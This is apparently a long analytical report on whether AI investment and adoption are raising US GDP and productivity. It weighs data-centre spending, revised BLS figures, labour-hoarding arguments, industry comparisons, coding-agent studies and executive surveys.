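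In a 2026 study cited by Chinn, Bigot and Espic attribute about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth. Rising pay looks like a weak alternative explanation. Baker calculates that total wages rose by only 0.6% after inflation over the past year, far too little to support consumption growth of 3.8%. People have also been drawing on their savings.

If share prices merely stop rising, the gain disappears from growth, because consumption stays at its new level instead of climbing further. Chinn estimates that a year of flat household wealth would lower consumption growth by about one percentage point and GDP growth by two-thirds of a point. In Furman's model, an end to the data-centre boom combined with a loss of the AI share gains would lower growth by about half a point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession.

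### When data centres start selling

A finished data centre also contributes to GDP by selling its services. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that the $4.5 million rack would earn between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year at the prices cloud companies advertised in October 2025. Running it costs only about $0.2 million. If data centres stay fully booked, the annual value of their services could match or exceed the original investment. Those services count as American output, while the rack does not.

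Not all of that income adds to GDP, because GDP includes only final products. The payment counts in full if a household subscribes to a chatbot, a foreign firm rents an American server or the government pays to run a model. It also counts if an AI company rents servers to train a new model, since statisticians treat research as investment. But if an insurer rents servers to process claims, the payment is a cost of producing insurance. The increase in the cloud company's output is offset by an equal fall in the insurer's contribution to GDP, so GDP rises only if the insurer sells more or spends less on other purchases.

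Industry figures suggest that these sales already matter to growth. According to Apricitas, the computing infrastructure industry, which includes data centres, contributed 0.57 percentage points of the 4.4% annualised growth in the third quarter of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology industries accounted for about 40% of growth in the first half of that year, measured by what each industry produced. That is more than investment alone would explain. But these industries also include a lot of ordinary software and web hosting, and the figures don't show how much output their customers gained.

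The rental estimate is probably too high as well. Large customers negotiate discounts from advertised prices, and AI companies have paid for much of their research with investors' money instead of income from users. Knightley cites bank data in which only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. If investors became less willing to fund research, demand for servers would fall.

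### Why the spending has to keep rising

Investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising, and imports make that contribution small. If companies increase their spending on American data centres by $200 billion each year and three-quarters of the extra money goes to imports, the spending raises GDP by another $50 billion each year, or about 0.15 percentage points of growth.

Furman's simulations, which include more of the economy, show the same pattern. Data-centre spending is likely to reach 1.6% of GDP above trend by the end of 2026. If it stays at that level, GDP will be 0.45% higher in late 2028 than it would have been without the boom, up from 0.3% now, and the effect will level off. If spending keeps growing by half a per cent of GDP a year, the gain reaches 0.7%. Neither path comes close to changing the long-run growth rate.

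Reports of Goldman's forecasts disagree about when the boost to growth will fade. 方 reports that the bank expects spending by the large cloud companies to peak as a share of American GDP in the fourth quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that the bank expects the largest yearly change in AI investment's share of GDP to come in the first half of 2027. The two forecasts may refer to different groups of companies or countries. The boost shrinks when the yearly increases in spending shrink, even if spending is still reaching record levels.

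The arithmetic is even less favourable to the claim that growth is accelerating. If three-quarters of the equipment is imported, AI spending would have to rise by 2% of GDP every year to add half a percentage point to annual growth. After ten years it would take up an extra 20% of GDP, more than all private investment does today. For growth to keep accelerating, the increase in spending would have to get larger each year. Making more of the equipment in the United States would raise its contribution to growth, but only until most of it was made there.

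Investment can therefore support lasting growth only if the people and firms who use the computing power produce more with it. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs debatable and small.

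## Productivity statistics and the industries behind them

If AI is helping people to produce more, output per hour should be growing faster, and in the United States it is. It rose at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, entirely because output grew while total hours of work didn't change. The third quarter of 2025 looked just as good at first, when the Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, reported growth of 4.9%. Growth then averaged only about 1.3% over the next two quarters, judging by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' current figures.

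Longer comparisons are more reliable, but revisions affect them too. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* estimated growth over the past year, and the bureau raised that estimate to 2.4% a month later. Average growth since the end of 2019 was put at 2.0% a year in January 2026 and is now put at 2.3%, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Another year of 2.4% growth would have raised the average only to about 2.1%, so most of the increase comes from revisions to earlier years. In March, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked, with the largest changes in 2024 and 2025.

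The gains are very uneven. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the past year and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019. Productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0% over the past year, twice as fast as in the whole business sector. The government calculates corporate output from wages, profits and other incomes. Profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%, so part of the gap with the business sector may come from the accounting rather than from better ways of working.

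The euro area can't have had a similar pickup. Its GDP grew by an average of 0.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, so matching American productivity growth of 2.3% would have required total hours worked to fall by about 1.4% a year, but employment was rising. Slow GDP growth makes a pickup unlikely in Japan and the United Kingdom too. People in all these countries can use the same chatbots as Americans, so the availability of AI alone doesn't explain the difference.

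### A harvest in 2025?

In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the productivity gains from AI had finally become visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) sets out his reasoning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of the jobs that American employers added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. They had added 1.46 million in 2024. A nowcast put GDP growth in the fourth quarter at 3.7%. If output was growing quickly while employment barely rose, output per worker must have been increasing.

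Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% annual average of the previous decade. He concluded that the economy was leaving the first part of the J-curve, an investment phase in which firms reorganise and measured productivity suffers, and entering a "harvest phase".

Official estimates of fourth-quarter GDP growth came in well below the 3.7% nowcast. The first, published on 20 February, was 1.4%, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The government now puts it at 0.2%. Because these rates are annualised, the gap between 3.7% and 0.2% means that output at the end of 2025 was about 0.9% lower than the nowcast implied. The revision that removed 403,000 jobs lowered employment by only about a quarter of one per cent. The later correction to GDP was therefore more than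 three times as large, and it reduced measured productivity, whereas the jobs revision had raised it.

If the 2.7% compares the end of 2025 with the end of 2024, the revision would lower it by the full 0.9 points, to 1.8%. If it compares the two years' averages, the revision would lower it by only about 0.2 points, because only one quarter out of four is affected. Both adjustments are somewhat too large, because the weak quarter was partly due to a federal shutdown and the official productivity figures leave out government.

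In March 2026 the bureau reported that annual average productivity rose 2.1% in 2025, and that productivity rose 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). That is faster than in the 2010s, but close to the long-run average of about 2%. The revision removes the evidence for a sudden take-off at the end of the year, but the slower improvement since 2022 remains.

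The jobs figures may also be flawed. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* explains that many businesses include unauthorised immigrants when they report their headcount to the bureau, but leave them out of the state insurance records that the bureau later uses to correct the count. If so, the correction removes people who are still working, which would make hours look too low and productivity too high.

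Even a growth rate of 2.7% would not have shown that AI was responsible. The Economist calculates that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. It also says that tighter immigration policy removes many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, which raises the average without making anyone more productive. *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, in The Decoder, adds that spending on data centres may explain much of the GDP growth Brynjolfsson cited, and that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Brynjolfsson said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

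### Machines, effort and technology

Most of the pickup in productivity growth since 2023 has come from sources other than better technology. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) divides growth in output per hour in American business into parts. Total factor productivity (TFP) in this table also excludes the effects of changes in workers' skills and experience and of more intense use of staff and machines.

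| Percentage points a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| From TFP | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| From everything else | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Productivity growth rose by one percentage point after 2022, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for 0.2 points of that. TFP grew almost three times as fast during the computer boom as it has since 2023. Capital and more intense use of resources together now contribute 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution.

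The adjustment for intensity matters because a busy firm can look like an innovative one. If a restaurant fills twice as many tables with the same cooks and ovens, its output per hour doubles without any new technology. Economists can't observe effort directly, so they usually infer it from hours per worker, because a firm that suddenly needs more output will probably ask its staff to stay late, work harder and run the machines for longer at the same time. Subtracting the estimated growth in utilisation from TFP growth gives the growth in utilisation-adjusted TFP.

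The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) applies this method every quarter. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, TFP grew by 1.1%, but utilisation grew by about 1.5%, so utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.42%. Its annualised growth rate was 2.4% in the third quarter of 2025, 0.3% in the fourth, and then −2.1% and −2.2% in the first two quarters of 2026.

The measured fall of 2% a year more likely means that the method overestimated effort, or that the quarterly data are noisy, than that American technology got worse while AI systems were improving rapidly. The series, last updated in August, also stops before the strong third quarter. But a fall is not evidence of a boom, and the longer average of 0.7% a year doesn't have the same problem with noise.

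The official annual figures, which aren't adjusted for utilisation, don't show an acceleration either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025, when output grew by 2.6% and the combined input of capital and labour by 1.7%. TFP grew by 1.5% in 2024 and faster in 2023, so its growth slowed for two years in a row while more people were using AI.

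Productivity statistics can be inconclusive even after a technology boom has begun. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% probability that the economy is in a fast period if it uses labour productivity, but only 21% if it uses utilisation-adjusted TFP. The bank's economists found a similar split when they ran the model on data ending in 1997, when a boom was already under way. Both probabilities were rising, and the one based on labour productivity was higher, but neither was conclusive.

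This is a good reason not to treat weak TFP as proof that nothing is happening, but a much weaker reason to expect a boom, because it rests on one precedent. Companies can also invest heavily and give their workers more equipment without TFP ever catching up.

### Firms that kept too many workers

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers a cyclical explanation in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, a practice economists call labour hoarding, because they expected demand to recover soon. When these firms later let staff go or stopped replacing those who left, they could produce as much as before in fewer hours, so productivity rose without new technology.

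Luck starts from the fact that output has grown at roughly its old pace. Labour productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4% a year after 2022, while annual growth in labour input fell by about 1.3 percentage points. For example, if output grows by 2.5% a year throughout and growth in hours falls from 1.8% to 0.5%, growth in output per hour rises from 0.7% to 2.0% a year, even though the economy is growing no faster.

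Luck acknowledges that firms might need fewer hours because AI does some of the work, so he also looks at capital. A wave of labour-saving technology should come with faster growth in equipment and software, but capital input grew more slowly than in 2013–2019. Li finds a larger contribution from capital, but the two findings are compatible if growth in hours slowed by more than growth in capital, because capital per hour would then have grown faster.

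He also cites the San Francisco Fed's series, in which utilisation-adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The figure for the year ending one quarter later, −0.42%, supports him, but both are weak evidence because moving the window by one quarter changed the result by half a percentage point.

From 1995 to 2000, American output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, productivity rose mainly because employers cut hours faster than output fell or recovered. Luck thinks the present resembles 2009. He rejects a comparison with the quiet early years of the personal computer, from 1987 to 1995, because hours were rising then and, he says, are falling now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest figures show hours roughly flat, up 0.2% over the past year, while output grew by 2.6%,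 well below its late-1990s rate.

But slow growth in hours does not necessarily mean that employers are cutting staff. Li notes that unemployment has stayed near 4.1% since late 2024 even as job growth has dwindled, which suggests that growth in the supply of workers slowed along with growth in demand for them. If immigration policy is holding down the workforce, hours could keep growing slowly for years, without a return to the old hiring pattern.

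Labour hoarding can help to explain the timing of productivity growth since 2022, but not why output per hour is above its old trend. Hoarding should lower productivity while firms keep extra workers, then raise it by the same amount when they let them go. The two effects should cancel out between a date before the pandemic and one after the adjustment. But productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, and output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate of 1.5%.

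Luck could reply that firms have gone beyond normal staffing and are working people unusually hard. The rise in estimated utilisation supports this, and the effect would also be temporary, since people can't work harder every year. More capital per hour probably explains part of the 5% as well. Neither explanation requires AI to have made anyone better at their job, but both differ from hoarding.

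The cause of the acceleration matters for public finances. Luck estimates that if the whole labour-driven part disappeared, the US government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than if it lasted. The Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb is that each 0.1 points of annual productivity growth is worth about $300 billion over a decade, so his estimate corresponds to about 0.7 points a year, or two-thirds of the pickup he measures.

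### Do industries that use AI grow faster?

National productivity figures reflect everything that affects productivity, so several economists have compared industries instead. If AI is raising productivity, it should do so most in the industries that use it most. Like comparing countries, comparing industries removes the effect of anything that affects them all equally.

Luck used six measures of AI exposure, which estimate how much of an industry's work AI could do or already does. One is an index based on about two million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He tested whether industries with higher scores had a larger slowdown in hours after 2022, or a larger acceleration in productivity through 2024. None of the six measures predicted either outcome.

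He then replaced AI exposure with a measure of how many surplus workers each industry had kept through 2021. Industries with more surplus workers had a significantly larger slowdown in hours. When he put this measure and an AI measure into the same regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant, surplus workers still predicted the slowdown and AI exposure still didn't.

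This is good evidence that AI had not transformed whole industries by 2024, and Luck claims no more than that. He accepts that AI could have had large effects in particular firms without changing an industry's total. The data also end before AI agents could do much of the work they do now.

The evidence for hoarding is incomplete. Luck reports that hoarding predicts which industries slowed their growth in hours, but not that it predicts which ones became more productive. An industry that cut its staff might also have cut its output, leaving it no more productive. Errors in the data could also produce some of the link between hoarding and slower growth in hours. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would seem to have kept too many workers that year and cut back afterwards, even if its workforce never changed.

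Syverson's comparison, in the Economic Innovation Group paper, is more favourable to AI. He multiplied each sector's productivity growth by its share of total hours to get its contribution to national productivity growth, and calculated how much that contribution changed from 2007–19 to 2019–25. He then compared the change with the share of the sector's firms, weighted by employment, that used AI in 2025, according to a Census Bureau survey. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

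Sectors that had adopted more AI had a larger pickup in productivity growth, but with so few sectors, the correlation is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakens it most, because its productivity accelerated sharply even though few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson says that to exclude retail is "to live dangerously", and he is right to be wary, because dropping one inconvenient sector from a short list can strengthen many weak correlations. There is also a historical reason to keep retail in. According to The Economist, much of the productivity revival of the 1990s took place in retail, where computers transformed logistics and stock control.

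Even with retail excluded, it is unclear whether AI adoption raised productivity. The survey measured adoption at the end of the 2019–25 period, and firms that were already becoming more productive may have had more money and better managers to try AI. About half of the period also came before ChatGPT was released.

Li used a later period, comparing contributions in 2024–25 with those in 2006–19. An effect from AI should be more likely to appear in this period because more firms were using it. Of the four sectors with the highest adoption, professional services had the largest rise in contribution of any industry, but the contributions from information, finance and education didn't grow faster than before. With only two years of data, one good or bad year can change the ranking.

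*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds a more positive result in the government's detailed industry accounts. In its main model, AI is associated with higher productivity, lower use of inputs, and a shift towards younger and less educated workers. But the result weakens under different assumptions about timing.

| Comparison | Measure of AI | Period | Link with productivity |
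|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | six exposure measures | after 2022, through 2024 | none |
| Economic Innovation Group | share of firms using AI, by employment | 2019–25 against 2007–19 | positive but possibly chance, stronger without retail |
| Li | adoption in Census surveys | 2024–25 against 2006–19 | none overall, but a rise in professional services |
| Highfill and Samuels | estimates within the industry accounts | main model | positive, but depends on timing |

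An effect that appears or vanishes depending on which years and sectors are included is probably small so far. It could still be real, because with only around twenty sectors, even a true effect of a few tenths of a percentage point a year would be hard to separate from other changes in those sectors.

### The information sector

The clearest productivity gains are in the industry that sells AI. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. That is about 6 percentage points above the sector's average growth of 7.7% a year since 2010.

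The sector employs only 1.8% of American workers. If it is weighted by employment, much as in Syverson's method, its extra 6 points of growth add about 0.1 points to national productivity growth. But information workers produced, on average, about four times as much as the average worker at the start of 2024, so the sector makes up roughly 7% of output. If it is weighted by output, as is more usual, the extra growth adds about 0.4 points. That would be a large part of the national pickup, so Syverson's weighting may understate the contribution of the sectors where AI matters most.

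Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics thinks AI is already making a large contribution here. Ma reports his argument that technology companies first cut jobs because they had hired too many people in the pandemic, but kept cutting while their output boomed. Overhiring alone would not explain the later cuts.

However, output per worker is a poor guide to efficiency in an industry that is investing heavily in servers. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024*, the sector's output grew by 4.1% in 2024 while its labour input fell by 0.9%, so output per unit of labour rose by about 5%. Capital input grew by 6.5% and TFP by only 0.8%, so most of the gain in output per unit of labour came from other inputs, including more equipment. If the same was true in 2025 and 2026, much of the 13.7% is a result of the investment boom.

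The gain is also mainly in producing AI and other digital services. That production, like Taiwan's chip exports, can grow whether or not the customers become more productive.

### A narrower year

The official industry figures for 2025, published in November 2026, make a broad AI boom look less likely. Total factor productivity (TFP) rose in only 7 of 19 major industries (37%), led by wholesale trade, Targeted News Service reports. In 2024, it rose in 13 of 21 (62%), led by retail and agriculture, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page. The two counts cover different numbers of industries, so the shares are not exactly comparable.

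A general-purpose technology should eventually raise productivity in most industries. In 2025 AI use was spreading, but the number of industries with rising productivity fell. This count is crude because it ignores how large each industry is and how much its productivity rose. TFP across private business still grew by 0.8%, so the industries that improved must have been large or have improved a lot.

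Wholesale trade isn't among the sectors with the highest AI adoption. Its TFP had fallen by 1.2% in 2024, so part of its gain may be a rebound. Companies also stockpiled goods in 2025 to avoid tariffs, and much of that trade would have passed through wholesalers. They could well have handled the extra volume without hiring, and the sector's labour productivity did rise by 4.4% as hours fell.

More detailed data on output per hour support the same conclusion. Labour productivity rose in 35 of 46 wholesale and retail industries in 2025, but in only 15 of 30 selected service industries and 41 of 85 in manufacturing and mining. Shops and warehouses have used software and robots to manage stock for decades, and some of those systems count as AI. But the recent excitement is about language models, whose most obvious uses are in offices, so one would expect their effects to appear first outside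 wholesale and retail.

### AI arrived after the pickup began

Syverson dates the faster trend to the middle of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that the recent pickup probably reflects causes already at work before generative AI spread. They find that AI's effect on national productivity growth has been small so far.

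AI use in late 2024 was still too limited to explain the whole pickup in productivity growth. Surveys that The Economist cites put the share of work hours involving generative AI at 4.1%. By then, 0.7 points of extra growth a year since mid-2022 had added about 1.75% to output per hour. For AI to account for all of that, workers would have needed to be more than 40% more productive on average during the hours they used it, and to turn all the time they saved into extra output.

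The argument is weaker for 2025 and 2026. The share of hours had risen to 5.7% by the middle of 2025, and the proportion of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025. AI could have replaced the original causes as they faded, keeping the growth rate at about 2.2% with no visible break.

Luck's explanation should become easier to test with time, because firms can release hoarded workers only once. If output per hour keeps growing at well over 2% a year after hiring has recovered, hoarding won't explain it. Hiring hasn't recovered yet. Employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026 and cut jobs in November, Mutikani reports. But hiring may stay low even if the cyclical adjustment has ended, because fewer immigrants are arriving. Economists would then have to rely on TFP and industry data to tell the two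 explanations apart.

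## Experiments, firm surveys and the gap between tasks and output

Studies of people at work find much larger gains from AI than industry or national statistics do. In software, where researchers can follow work from the first line of code to the customer, most of the gain is lost before release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools nearly tripled how often developers recorded changes to their code but raised the number of new versions they released by only about 30%.

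### From support agents to coding agents

In the best-known early study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 14% more problems per hour. Novices improved by 35%, while the most experienced agents hardly improved, according to Hazan's *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (2026). In another early experiment, ChatGPT cut the time spent on professional writing tasks by 40%. Acemoglu's 27% cost saving is the average of the 14% and 40% results.

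In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group with 758 consultants, those who used GPT-4 were 25% faster than colleagues without AI on tasks that suited the model, but more likely to get the answer wrong on work beyond its abilities. None of these early studies tested AI agents.

Trials with programmers have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites three in which developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. But in early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they already knew, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

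The choice of tasks probably explains much of this disagreement. Researchers prefer short, self-contained tasks that can be clearly scored, and AI does well on these. A study of a single company by He and colleagues found that AI raised developers' output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The average gain on tasks that suit AI therefore overstates the gain across a whole job.

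The people and firms that adopt AI first are unusual too. At the same company, early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues before they started using it. Simply comparing users with non-users would have made that difference look like an effect of AI.

Few randomised trials have tested the newest agents, and such trials are getting harder to run because most people now use AI. After February 2026, He and colleagues could find only 36 developers at the company who still worked without it. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from comparing the same people before and after they adopted AI.

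### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code.

He and colleagues followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 a month by April 2026.

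AI's contribution to this doubling is less certain. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its old level with heavier use. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so it could reflect better models, AI tools that the usage logs missed or something unrelated to AI. Two stricter statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

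The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to impress managers who count pull requests. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured what the extra code was worth to the company or its customers.

Reviewing became the bottleneck as the company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took on more of the work, and by the end they were checking 84% of pull requests. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also suggest that teams turn to AI review because they have more code than they can read.

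Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality didn't collapse. But this measure wouldn't capture problems that take years to appear, such as code that nobody on the staff understands.

The company is close to a best case. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and the monthly cost of its main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer over nine months. That is about $19 per pull request, a small amount compared with an engineer's pay. He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

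### From code to customers

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows output as a multiple of its level before adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while agents write and edit code themselves.

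| Measure of output | Autocomplete only | Autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

People may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate these effects. Demirer and colleagues checked this by running the same comparison for two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, so busyness can't explain most of a 180% rise.

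Part of the drop from the top of the table to the bottom comes from how output is measured. Agents write wordier code, so a 17-fold increase in lines overstates the increase in work. Each release counts once however many improvements it contains, so if releases are getting bigger, 30% understates the gain.

Demirer and colleagues attribute much of the fall to weak links. Someone has to decide what to build, check that the parts work together, review the result and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code arriving at each stage and the human work done there, so the two are even poorer substitutes than the software and installation work in the earlier example.

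But the bottleneck can move as AI takes on more steps. Pull requests barely increased with autocomplete, which helped only with writing code, and more than doubled with agents, which can create pull requests themselves. If AI also takes over reviewing and testing, as it had begun to do at the company that ordered a doubling, more of the gain should reach the finished product.

The two studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. He and colleagues found that the gains grew as developers used AI more, and that AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after any of three model releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was steady for months and then jumped when a better model came out in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues probably have the better evidence, since the other study had so few non-users left for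 comparison. The cause matters for growth because the benefits of practice run out sooner than improvements in the models might.

Even a released product adds little to the economy if nobody uses it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome browser extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. But Demirer and colleagues found that total use of each month's new apps over their first three months didn't rise in any of the three stores where they could measure it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

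Many of the additional apps may be poor, or they may be good but people have limited time to find and try new ones. The data can't separate these explanations. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, such as an insurer's new claims system, even if it saves a lot of money.

An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), found a similar gap between AI use and output across programmers generally. It trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 80 million contributions to open-source projects. AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but raised the amount of code people contributed by only 3.6%, and nearly all of the gain went to experienced programmers. The contributions date from 2019 to 2024, so most came before agents.

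### What executives report

Surveys cover far more of the economy than software studies, but they depend on people knowing what would have happened without AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives around the end of 2025. On average, they thought AI had raised their firm's output per worker by 1.8% in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0% in 2026, according to the paper's *Internet Appendix* (2026). The median answer for 2025 was zero.

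The same executives' answers to separate questions about revenue and employment imply smaller gains. Subtracting AI's effect on employment from its effect on revenue gives an increase in revenue per worker of 0.6% in 2025 and 1.8% in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue rises some time after the work improves, and point out that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to those implied for 2026. But the 2026 figures are the same executives' forecasts, so they can't confirm that the extra revenue will come.

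These forecasts look too high against the national statistics. American output per hour rose by 2.4% from all causes in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If AI had contributed 3.0 points, productivity would otherwise have fallen. Even a contribution of 1.8 points would leave only 0.6 points for everything else, less than half the growth rate of the 2010s.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains. They surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 89% said AI had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain over that period was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year. Executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.3%. When nearly 9,000 executives in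 seven countries answered similar questions in summer 2026, they estimated past gains at 0.2% a year and future gains at 0.6%.

Small gains could be missing from these averages. Executives chose from a few broad categories, and the smallest positive one covered anything up to 5%, so an executive who suspected a gain of 0.5% might well have answered "no impact". If all the firms that gave that answer had gained 0.5%, the average over three years would be about 0.7% instead of 0.29%.

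Individuals' reports of the time AI saves them seem more likely to be too high, as METR's trial showed. In a survey by the training company Section, reported by People Matters, 19% of executives but only 2% of non-managerial staff said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, only 7% of executives used AI for more than five hours a week. A few people might save far more time than they spend using AI, by having agents do a day's work from a short instruction, but probably not a fifth of all executives.

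Adding up firms' gains can also overstate the national gain. Baslandze and colleagues found the largest gains at firms that invested in AI to improve their products or reach more customers, while a focus on cutting labour costs made no clear difference. If a company uses AI to win customers from a competitor, its revenue per worker rises and the competitor's falls, but national output rises only if the customers get something better or cheaper.

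Administrative records don't rely on people to judge their own gains. Yotzov and colleagues report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used such records to study workers and workplaces in Denmark, and estimated that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment as of 2024. This is good evidence against a large early disruption of the job market, but weaker evidence about output, because someone who writes a report in half the time usually earns the same salary that month. The data also predate most use of AI agents.

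### How much people use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the survey. The Census Bureau's figure for American firms stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (2026). In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, the figure was 78%. Their list of technologies included robotics, image processing and image generation, and an executive could report using one of these if a single department was trying it out. In the European Union, Hazan reports that 20% of firms use AI, with rates of 52% among large firms and 17% among small ones.

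Hours of use are more informative about productivity than adoption rates. About 36% of American workers were using generative AI by December 2025, according to Hazan, but the OECD's low figure for daily use suggests that many of them use it only occasionally. Averaged over users and non-users, American employees spend about 1.8 hours a week using it, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. That is roughly 5% of their working time.

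Use is growing quickly from this low level. British executives' use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year, and the seven-country average for executives had reached 2.1 hours by summer 2026.

### From hours saved to national output

A simple multiplication turns these figures into an estimate for the whole economy:

*gain in output per hour = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent using it × time saved per hour of use × share of saved time that becomes output*

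Suppose that 40% of workers use AI for 12% of their hours, which matches the average of 1.8 hours a week. Each hour of use saves 15 minutes, and half of the saved time becomes output. Then:

*0.40 × 0.12 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.006*

Output per hour is 0.6% higher than it would be without AI. The pickup in American productivity growth since mid-2022 has added roughly 3% to it, so on these assumptions AI accounts for about a fifth of that gain.

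The first two numbers come from surveys and are fairly reliable, but the time saved is less certain. In the customer-support study, workers did as much in an hour with AI as in 1.14 hours without it, a saving of about 8 minutes per hour of use. In the writing experiment, the saving was 40 minutes. Both studies used tasks that suited AI, but this matters less here than in a forecast for all work, because people also choose to use AI where it helps them most.

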